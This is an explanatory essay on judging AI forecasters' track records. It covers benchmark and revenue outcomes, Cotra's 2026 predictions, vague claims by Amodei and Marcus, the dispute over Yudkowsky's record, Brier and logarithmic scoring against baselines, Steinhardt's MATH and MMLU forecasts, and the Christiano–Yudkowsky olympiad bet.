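She rejected the third excuse herself, because the figure she had multiplied was annualised. The record should keep the $17 billion as a miss and note the faulty baseline beside it. The growth rate is more useful than the dollar figure for judging an AGI date. She expected growth of 3.6 times, and the actual increase was about 4.8 times.

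### When the test changes after the forecast

Some outcomes in the same survey are as debatable as the revenue baseline. OSWorld tests whether an AI system can do simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first reported a best score of 66.3% for the end of 2025, then corrected it to 72.6%. A forecast of 70% would have been too high by the first figure and too low by the second.

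OSWorld had also changed by the time anyone checked the December 2024 forecasts of its score. Its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

FrontierMath had a different problem because its starting and final scores came from different evaluators. OpenAI measured the starting score, about 24% for o3, and Epoch AI measured the year-end score of 40.7%. In Epoch AI's runs, o3 scored at most 18.7%. The year's improvement was about 17 points if one mixes evaluators and 22 points if one uses only Epoch AI's scores. Someone who correctly predicted the final score may still have misjudged how fast models were improving.

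Other results were incomplete. The RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems, and the survey's organisers had a score for Gemini 3 Pro but not for some rival models that might have done better. The median entrant had also given a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating, but OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so nobody can now say whether that forecast was reasonable.

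An evaluator can prevent some of the problems caused by changing tests by recording the test's version, who runs it and which models count with each prediction. When a question becomes impossible to settle, the evaluator should mark it void and leave it visible. Otherwise, an evaluator could easily drop a forecaster's worst predictions on the grounds that the test had changed.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

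In mid-January 2026 Cotra published a new set of forecasts, to be judged as of 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. An event that happens before then can count as a success immediately, but the numerical forecasts stay open until the deadline.

| Question | Value in January | Cotra's forecast | Latest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours (20th percentile 15, 80th about 40) | At least 16 hours, measured in spring |
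| Top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 154 | 169 | 167 in September |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion ($60–300 billion) | Perhaps $135 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
| Hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | AI failed the equivalent problem in 2025 | About 80% likely to be solved | Solved in July |

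Cotra decided within two months that her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was much too low. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, posted on 5 March, Cotra (2026) guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She now works at METR, so she has an inside view of the organisation whose test will settle the question. The March guess belongs in her record as a new prediction, made with two more months of news, and does not replace the 24-hour forecast.

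METR may never be able to say which guess was closer. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because the test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

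Cotra allowed for this in her January forecast, where she described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to measure accurately, and probably around 40 hours in reality. If METR ends the year unable to give a figure, an evaluator could reasonably say the outcome fell near or above the top of her range. But that conclusion would depend on interpreting what she meant, so it would be less secure than one based on comparing two numbers.

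On the Epoch index, she followed the trend. The top score was rising by 15.5 points a year, which would take it from 154 to between 169 and 170. Epoch AI's September figure of 167 was for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. The two are level on the index, according to thezvi's *AI #195*.

The answer could also depend on whether unreleased models count. METR's November report on Anthropic included internal models, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the most recent of these raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Cotra's starting value of 154 was for a public model, so it makes sense to count only public models at the end as well.

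The revenue figures come from press reports and need the most caution. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reported that Anthropic was approaching $45 billion in early May. In August, Reuters cited an unnamed source saying the company had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI near $70 billion at the end of September. The last two figures add up to about $135 billion, but they are from different dates and leave out xAI. That total is above her median but well within her range, and only December's revenue will count.

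Cotra also chose pairs of tasks in five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one, so she expected roughly four successes among the first five and one among the rest. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, graded them as of 13 August:

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
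| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
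| Mathematics | Solve the hardest olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the grading, and their answers differed on whether AI had organised a birthday party. Fable rated it likely that this had happened without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely that AI had organised one at all. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer but left the result unclear.

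The mathematics task shows why a prediction has to be judged by its original wording. By August, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Cotra therefore felt that her prediction had failed "in spirit", but the task was to write a publishable paper from scratch, and several people told her that AI could not explain its research well enough. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even that would not by itself show that AI had completed the task, since a person took part.

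The *Slay the Spire 2* prediction also exists in two versions. One requires a win rate comparable to a top player's. The version in the August post requires one comparable to that of a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is easier. AI had reached neither by August, so the difference has not mattered yet.

### Cotra's AGI date

By 2022 Cotra had moved her AGI date from the 2050s to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. In her January 2026 list she gave no median year, but she put a 5% chance on AI outperforming the leading human expert in every field by the end of 2026, and 10% on near-full automation of AI research. In March she kept the 10% estimate and said that automation was much more likely in the next three or five years than in 2026.

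Cotra's latest statement on the subject is from 6 November 2026. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her 2022 date is too old to stand in for her present view, so an evaluator should list the November statement, but as a conditional claim, not a median. Recording it as "Cotra predicts AGI in 2027" would be wrong because it includes no probability that the acceleration will compound.

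### Claims that are hard to grade

On 10 March 2025, Amodei made one of the most widely repeated predictions about AI. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The deadlines, September 2025 and March 2026, are clear enough. But he did not say whether he meant code at Anthropic, at technology companies or everywhere, and these would give very different results.

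Amodei also did not say how to measure the share. It could be the share of lines typed, of lines in finished products, or of the work that went into them. He said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, so he was not predicting that 90% of their work would disappear.

Anthropic's own later figures leave it unclear whether Amodei's prediction came true. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code product, said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The lower figure came later, so the two probably measure different things. If we judge the prediction by merged code at Anthropic, and "over 80%" means less than 90%, Amodei was still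 wrong eight months after his first deadline. If Cherny's figure is right, the prediction may have come true at Anthropic, though we can't tell from his remark when. Across all the world's software, it was very probably false in September 2025.

The fair entry for Amodei's prediction is therefore "false if it meant all code, uncertain if it meant Anthropic's", since neither supporters nor critics should get to pick only the reading that suits them. Observer reports that he made a similar claim at Davos in January 2026, saying the industry was six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering from start to finish. That window closes in January 2027, and "most" will also be open to different readings.

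Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction about powerful AI at all, though it puts the chance of that prediction coming true at around 6%. It criticizes the company for not defining its terms precisely or saying what should happen along the way. With intermediate predictions, readers could have started checking Anthropic's view well before 2027.

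Predictions by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, raise the same problem. In his list for 2024, he predicted no robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that AI models present as fact), only modest lasting adoption by companies, and modest profits. He later judged that the list had held up well. Much of it probably had, but "robust" and "modest" have no thresholds, and Marcus scored the predictions himself. A company whose revenue triples while it loses billions of dollars could count as a success or a failure.

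His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* improved on this by sorting the items by confidence. A few were precise, such as the prediction that no single system would manage more than four of ten named tasks by the end of the year. Others were vague, including the claim that AI agents would be far from reliable except possibly in very narrow uses. An evaluator should score the precise items, set the vague ones aside, and report how many there were of each. By the same method, Amodei would have few predictions about code that could be scored.

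Vague predictions often come from people who already like or dislike the technology. A writer for the magazine The Argument reviewed people's AI predictions for 2025 and was struck by how badly those made "from vibes" had done. These included the assumption that a technology the forecaster hates can't be economically important.

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo gives AI a more than 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil gives it about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, about five years earlier than the date he gave in April 2025. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. These are useful predictions from someone with a late date, but they still need probabilities and a rule, set now,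 for how much practice the AI may have with each game. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and that term also needs a definition before the year begins.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for more than two decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and many people give his forecasts great weight. In 2022 two critics asked whether his record justified that weight.

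In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 criticized Yudkowsky for mocking others who had slowly moved their AI dates in a direction he said he had foreseen years before. Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky had not published a body of scoreable predictions to compare with those on Metaculus, so nobody could tell whether he had been ahead.

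In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel reported that around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, Yudkowsky had expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also listed examples he considered more debatable, including Yudkowsky's confidence that AI progress would come in a sudden leap and would not need much computing power.

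Yudkowsky and his defenders replied that he was very young when he made the earliest predictions and had long since disowned them. They also objected that Garfinkel had picked out Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes, such as taking the risks of AI seriously long before most researchers did. Garfinkel had said he was not attempting a balanced account.

Both sides have a point about selection. The nanotechnology prediction was not about AI, and its deadline was too distant for a record of near-term predictions. The 2001 prediction is more relevant because it is a very rare example of an AGI date that has already failed. The record should include it and note Yudkowsky's age at the time, though it is little evidence of how he forecasts now. But the successes his defenders cite mostly lack dates and probabilities, so they can't establish that he was ahead of Metaculus. His best-known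 scoreable AI prediction is the probability he gave in 2021 that AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025.

In November 2026, when many forecasters were rushing to earlier dates, thezvi scolded them for not having changed their minds months before. Anyone who wants to know whether that criticism is fair has to look up what those forecasters had predicted. Some people think arguing over old predictions is a distraction, and thezvi wrote in the same post that "Past predictive failures are not what is important." That may be sound advice for someone preparing for an emergency.

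## Scoring the predictions against simple baselines

After listing a forecaster's dated predictions with their outcomes, the evaluator can score them. Two formulas are standard for yes-or-no questions. In both, p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- The Brier score is (p − o)². Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.
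- The logarithmic score is log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect, someone who always answers 50% gets −1, and there is no lower limit.

Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has probability q, but reports p, has an expected Brier score of

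q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability p affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. Some plausible formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between p and o, a person who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

The two scores can disagree. Suppose Clare and Dan forecast the same ten AI milestones:

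| Forecaster | Probability given to what happened | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clare | 60% every time | 0.16 | −0.74 |
| Dan | 99% nine times, 0.1% once | 0.10 | −1.01 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% every time | 0.25 | −1.00 |

Dan is ahead on the Brier score, but on the logarithmic score he does slightly worse than someone who knows nothing. His one terrible answer adds a penalty of almost ten points on the logarithmic score, while the Brier penalty for any answer is at most 1. The logarithmic score suits arguments about AGI dates, which are often about whether an early arrival deserves a probability of 20% or 1%. But a single careless "0%" makes the score infinitely bad if the event happens, so reporting both scores is sensible.

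A Brier score also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model in its sample. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters on other questions, and 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. GPT-4.5's lower score doesn't mean it beat the second group of superforecasters, because the questions differed. Some tournaments also use Brier's original formula, which gives twice the score for a yes-or-no question.

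Good calibration is not enough either. Around 70% of the questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve "No", so someone who answered 30% to all of them without reading them would be almost perfectly calibrated. Their Brier score would be 0.21, which is better than that of someone who answered 50% every time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists a second component of the score, which statisticians call resolution. In this sense, resolution means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, and is unrelated to how a question resolves.

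The Forecasting Research Institute has also made the scale easier to read. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, since March 2026 the institute has converted Brier scores into an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The conversion doesn't change any rankings or correct for easy questions.

### Percentiles and coverage

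Many AI forecasts give a probability distribution over a number, such as a benchmark score. Once the outcome is known, the evaluator can find its percentile, which is the probability the forecaster gave to a result that low or lower. A single percentile is weak evidence, because even an ideal forecaster sees a result above the 90th percentile one time in ten. Over many questions, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecaster keeps guessing too low, and if they bunch at both ends, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

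Coverage is a simpler check. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals. A forecaster can cheat by predicting that every benchmark score will be between 0% and 100%, so the evaluator must also consider the intervals' width. One proper scoring rule for an 80% interval adds its width to ten times the distance by which the outcome missed it, with lower totals being better.

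Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, applied the percentile test to 69 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress. Coverage was also reasonable, with the middle half of the Metaculus distribution containing the outcome on 31 of the 69 questions (45%).

These forecasts looked unbiased overall because two opposite errors offset each other. Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. On 15 questions, all about benchmarks, progress fell in the fastest quarter of the Metaculus distribution. Well-calibrated forecasts would have produced about eight such results on the 32 benchmark questions.

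### Two baselines

The "no change" baseline predicts that the latest value will still hold on the resolution date, and the "trend continues" baseline extends the recent rate of change. Both are free, so a forecaster deserves credit only for doing better than they do. With Brier scores, one way to express this is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A forecaster who scores 0.02 on questions where "no change" also scores 0.02 has a skill of zero. A score of 0.15 is much worse in raw terms, but it gives a skill of 0.5 if the baseline scores 0.30. A forecaster who predicts every January that AI won't be running a large company by December will get a very good Brier score for as long as that remains true, as will the "no change" baseline.

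These baselines are harder to beat than they sound. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat either of them. Prieto compared Metaculus forecasts with a weaker baseline, a flat distribution that treats every value in the permitted range as equally likely. About 70% of the forecasts beat it, but the average margin was only a third of what is usual for Metaculus.

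Either baseline can fail badly. On COCO, a test of recognising objects in images, Metaculus predicted almost no change over four months in 2021 and gave only a 25% chance of a score above 57.6. A new system then reached 58.7. On WikiSQL, which tests whether a model can turn questions into database queries, Metaculus predicted a best score of 91.6% by February 2023, but the best score was still 87.8%, the same as in June 2021.

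### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had helped create MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks. They covered 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. This is how they did in the first year:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
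| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals, so the intervals covered two of the four results. Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. The limit is a poor explanation for the miss on MATH, because Eli Lifland, who entered the contest, said he had not reached it on that question and called his own prediction "quite poor".

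A "no change" forecast would have done even worse on MATH, because the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The benchmark was so new that there was hardly any trend to extend. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If it had waited until 1 July, the official result would have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic.

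Steinhardt admitted that he would have done worse than the forecasters he had paid, and decided to register his own predictions. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he described spending an hour with his group listing considerations and then forecasting the scores for 30 June 2023. He also agreed to settle any ambiguity about the MATH result himself, which he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

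For MATH, he started with the trend. The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it from 50.3% to 85.1% in a year. He expected progress to slow to 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. Adding up the likely technical improvements also gave 71%. He then moved his median to 73% because the Metaculus community was at 74%.

| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | Error in points | MMLU | Error in points |
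| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 50.3% | −19.3 | 67.5% | −18.9 |
| Trend continues | 85.1% | +15.5 | 81.9% | −4.5 |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | −5.5 | 72.5% | −13.9 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | +3.4 | 82% | −4.4 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much. On MATH, his median was much closer to the result than either baseline. On MMLU, it was almost identical to the trend, so the result is no evidence of skill beyond extrapolation.

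Even that comparison depends on how one draws the trend. The 81.9% in the table uses Steinhardt's estimate of 1.2 points a month, starting from the published record. His own version started from 74.2%, the score he thought developers could reach by combining two existing models, and came to 89%, which would have beaten his median. Other periods in the historical data gave more extreme results. The rate over the previous 14 months implied 77%, and the rate over the latest three implied 97.5%. An evaluator who picks the period after seeing the result can make almost any forecaster look skilled or useless, so the baseline should be set in advance, like the prediction.

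Steinhardt reviewed the results in the summer of 2023. He ranked the Metaculus community about level with himself, perhaps slightly ahead, followed by the AI experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and finally Hypermind.

The middle of this ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts with what Metaculus by then expected for 2024. A well-calibrated forecaster has a 5% chance of an outcome above their 95th percentile. Based on Metaculus's forecasts, that chance was about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15% and 30% for the experts. The experts turned out to have given the actual results more probability than the superforecasters had.

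Steinhardt warned that his good results came from only two questions. The two were not independent, because a version of GPT-4 with extra mathematical training produced the MATH result and the standard GPT-4 produced the MMLU result. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few months later, his forecasts for both might have been too high.

### How the series ended

The later results for MATH are less complete. Metaculus opened its own version of Hypermind's question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), with the same dates. Metaculus lists 69.6% for June 2023 but leaves the next result blank, and the 2025 question was still unresolved in October 2025.

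In a separate question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the best score by the start of 2025, which was 94.8%. In 2021, Hypermind forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025. In July 2022, the Metaculus community expected 83% by June 2024 and 88% by June 2025, which was much closer but still too low.

The forecast that Steinhardt found hardest to believe in 2021 was far too cautious. He wrote that 80% by about 2028 would fit the forecasters' trend but seemed "wild" to him. OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% in September 2024.

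In July 2022, the Metaculus community's median forecasts for MMLU were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. The question, Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, excluded models trained specifically on the test's data and relied on a leaderboard in case of doubt. It was less clear which results counted for MATH. Soon after the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3%. A commenter who identified themselves as one of the benchmark's creators said that such results didn't count, and pointed to an early 2022 comment under Barnett's question. Another reader found nothing in the text of the Metaculus question that excluded them.

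### Grading the reasons

Steinhardt had published his reasoning along with his numbers, so he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He compared the improvements he had listed for MATH with his later estimate of what each contributed, in percentage points:

| Source of improvement | What he expected in 2022 | What he thought it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better selection among many attempted answers | 8 easily, up to 25 | Nothing that counted. Researchers gained about 10, but used training data that the rules excluded |
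| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1, because the new model had less of it |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More general training data | Not listed | 2 |

It bothered him that he had forgotten developers would train larger models on more data, and that he had not considered that a new model might be worse than the old one in some respect. He judged his reasoning "good but not great". For MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, but he had also listed better prompting, which the winning result did not use.

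This kind of grading depends much more on judgment than scoring a number does. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, and Steinhardt estimated how much step-by-step reasoning contributed partly from the gain that the other items left unexplained. His items add up to 18 points, while the actual rise was 19.3. He also graded his own predictions. When he listed better reasoning, he probably meant better ways of prompting a finished model, but the gain seems to have come from training the model on its own correct solutions, so a stricter grader might not have given him full credit.

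In judging a forecaster's AGI date, correct reasons for a near-term prediction are better evidence than a correct number. Errors can cancel over one year, as Steinhardt's partly did when he expected too much from mathematical training and too little from a larger model. They are unlikely to keep cancelling for twenty years, because some sources of progress run out sooner than others.

Better selection among answers, for example, could raise a model's score only up to a limit. Steinhardt noted that a medium-sized version of Minerva produced a correct solution somewhere in 256 attempts on at least 68% of the MATH problems, so a perfect method of picking the right attempt would have raised its score by about 25 points and no further. Someone who correctly forecast 70% for 2023 would have had reason to expect 95% in 2024 if they had based the forecast on larger and better-trained models, but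 not if they had based it on better selection.

The effect is larger when growth compounds. Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict that effective computation will grow by a factor of 4.5 next year. One expects a factor of 3 from spending and 1.5 from better algorithms, and the other expects the reverse. If spending stops growing after three years and algorithms keep improving at the rate each forecaster expects, their forecasts for the tenth year differ by a factor of 128. Scoring their forecasts of each component next year could tell them apart, even though they predict the same total.

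Two arguments still favor trusting numbers. A forecaster with a fluent theory can explain any result after it happens, and plain extrapolation often beats experts who have elaborate reasons. Both are also good arguments for having forecasters write down their reasons beforehand and estimate the size of each one's effect, as Steinhardt did. Someone who only extends a trend can earn a good record, but that record supports their AGI date only for as long as the trend lasts.

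### Ways a score can mislead

A benchmark that is nearly full makes forecasters look better than they are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a score as an S-shaped function of a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. If α is 1, a one-unit increase in capability raises a score from 50% to 73% in the middle of the curve but only from 95% to 98% near the top. A forecaster who misjudges capability by one unit is therefore off by 23 points in the middle and 3 near the top.

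Comparing log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), fixes this by undoing the S-shape. Metaculus's July 2022 forecast of 88% on MATH for June 2025 was about 7 points below the score AI had already reached by January 2025. In log-odds, that miss is as large as predicting 50% and getting 71%. The correction is rough because scores on benchmarks with faulty questions level off below 100%, but it is better than treating all percentage points as equal.

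Forecasts are also hard to compare when they were made at different times. After Steinhardt published his 2023 ranking, a reader who had taken part on Hypermind asked whether its poor result included predictions from 2021 that people had never updated. If so, old information explains part of Hypermind's deficit. At the other extreme, the Metaculus community's final forecast on Barnett's question was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. That accuracy is not impressive, because o1 had scored about 95% months earlier.

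The evaluator should compare forecasts standing on the same day. Metaculus instead averages a forecaster's points over the lifetime of a question, which rewards people for being right early. Later forecasts are not always better. The Metaculus median forecast of the June 2023 MATH score rose from 74% to 76.3% before forecasting closed, moving away from the actual result of 69.6%, which fell just below the middle half of the Metaculus distribution.

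A forecaster who always expects fast progress can score well in a fast year without any skill, as can one who always expects slow progress in a slow year. On three of Steinhardt's four benchmarks in 2022, a person who knew nothing about AI could have beaten the professional forecasters by adding a few points to their forecasts. Adding more benchmarks from the same year helps less than one might expect, because one strong new model can raise the scores on all of them.

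The mix of people in a contest can make this worse. In the survey of 2025 AI progress that Epoch AI wrote up, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. In a group like that, people who expect it early would fill most of the top places whether or not they are right about the date.

To tell skill from habitual optimism, the evaluator needs questions on which progress was disappointing. The tournament that Prieto analysed had several, including one on how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy in January 2022. Metaculus's forecast, among the largest errors in the tournament, was almost three times the actual figure, which was low because chip prices had soared after the pandemic. A forecaster who expected rapid gains on benchmarks but doubted that chips would be cheap would have shown skill, while one who was optimistic about both would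 have scored well on the benchmarks and very badly on the chips.

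## Weighing two forecasters who disagreed

When two forecasters give different probabilities for the same event, its outcome is evidence about which of them to trust. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the shift:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are an observer's relative trust in the two forecasters, and are 1 to 1 if the observer has no preference. The likelihood ratio is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose Eve gives an event 60% and Frank gives it 20%. If it happens, an observer who trusted them equally should favour Eve by 3 to 1. If it doesn't, the observer should favour Frank by 2 to 1, because Frank gave that outcome 80% and Eve gave it 40%.

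Likelihood ratios from separate questions multiply, which is awkward over a long record. It is easier to use their base-2 logarithms, measured in bits, because bits from independent questions add up. One bit is a likelihood ratio of two, and the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores on a question is the number of bits between them.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, were debating how suddenly AI would transform the world. They looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach the gold-medal standard, under the contestants' time limits, at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%.

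| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | 0.13 bit to Christiano |

The credit is lopsided because both men expected "no", so a "no" would have said little about either of them.

Yudkowsky's "at least" made the bet harder to score. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two if an AI won gold, so he asked him to name a higher figure in advance, which would also make Yudkowsky lose more if no AI won. Yudkowsky did not, and Christiano treated the prediction as a flat 16%. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, he would have gained 2.3 bits if an AI won gold and lost 0.6 if none did.

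One reader checked the figures by treating credibility as money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano stakes 333 so that, if he loses, he has 667 to Yudkowsky's 1,333, a ratio of 1 to 2. The reader set the betting odds at 9 to 1, which put Christiano ahead by 1.08 to 1 if he won. The exact odds come from the average of the two men's probabilities, 12%. At those odds, Yudkowsky stakes about 45, and a win gives Christiano 1,045 to Yudkowsky's 955, which is the 1.095 in the table.

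Yudkowsky's 16% scores one bit better than Christiano's forecast, but that does not make it a good forecast. On the logarithmic score, a gold medal gives Yudkowsky −2.64 and Christiano −3.64, both well below the −1 for saying 50%. A commenter who estimated 30% under Christiano's announcement would score 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy and said he would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual view.

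### How the bet came out

OpenAI and Google announced their gold-medal results two days apart in July 2025, each with 35 points out of 42. Three former olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, while the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

Christiano had already said what would make him concede. Before the contest he posted detailed terms on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet. He wanted a credible public announcement that an AI had met these conditions:

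- The AI existed before 15 July 2025, and nobody adjusted it after seeing the problems.
- It kept to the 4.5 hours that contestants get for each day's three problems.
- It submitted one proof per problem, though it could draft many and choose its favourite.
- It solved enough problems completely to win gold, with no partial credit.

He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt about adjustments if the attempt came within a week of the contest. By the companies' accounts, both results met these terms.

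The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too simply with each other or with the students' scores. He pointed out that a contestant's chances change greatly if the team leader can collect six students' attempts and submit only the best, or quietly withdraw if the attempts fail. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His warning matters less for the bet, because Christiano's terms explicitly let an AI choose among its own drafts.

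The evidence that Christiano conceded is second-hand. The Manifold market's rules required either man to acknowledge that an AI had succeeded, and a commenter under Christiano's original post reported that the market had "resolved to yes, with Paul confirming". Christiano's published terms give no reason to doubt that report.

Yudkowsky had talked about the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, without requiring the AI to exist before the contest. Christiano thought this looser version was slightly more likely and would have given it 10%. An AI won gold in July, which satisfied both versions.

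### The hardest problem

Christiano did better on a second prediction, in which he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this, so the result can't be used to compare the two forecasters.

Christiano set a rule for choosing the hardest problem in advance, instead of judging difficulty after seeing the problems. He would usually use the sixth problem, but would use the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the third was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. Combinatorics problems tend to need an original idea, which he thought would be difficult for AI.

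The rule mattered in 2024. According to Epoch AI (2025), Google's specialised system AlphaProof solved that year's sixth problem, which almost no human contestant solved. But the sixth problem was algebra and the third was combinatorics, so the third counted as the hardest under the rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. AlphaProof also took several days, far beyond the time limit. In 2025 the hardest problem was the sixth, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it. AI solved the hardest olympiad problem in July 2026, but the last contest that counted for the bet was in 2025.

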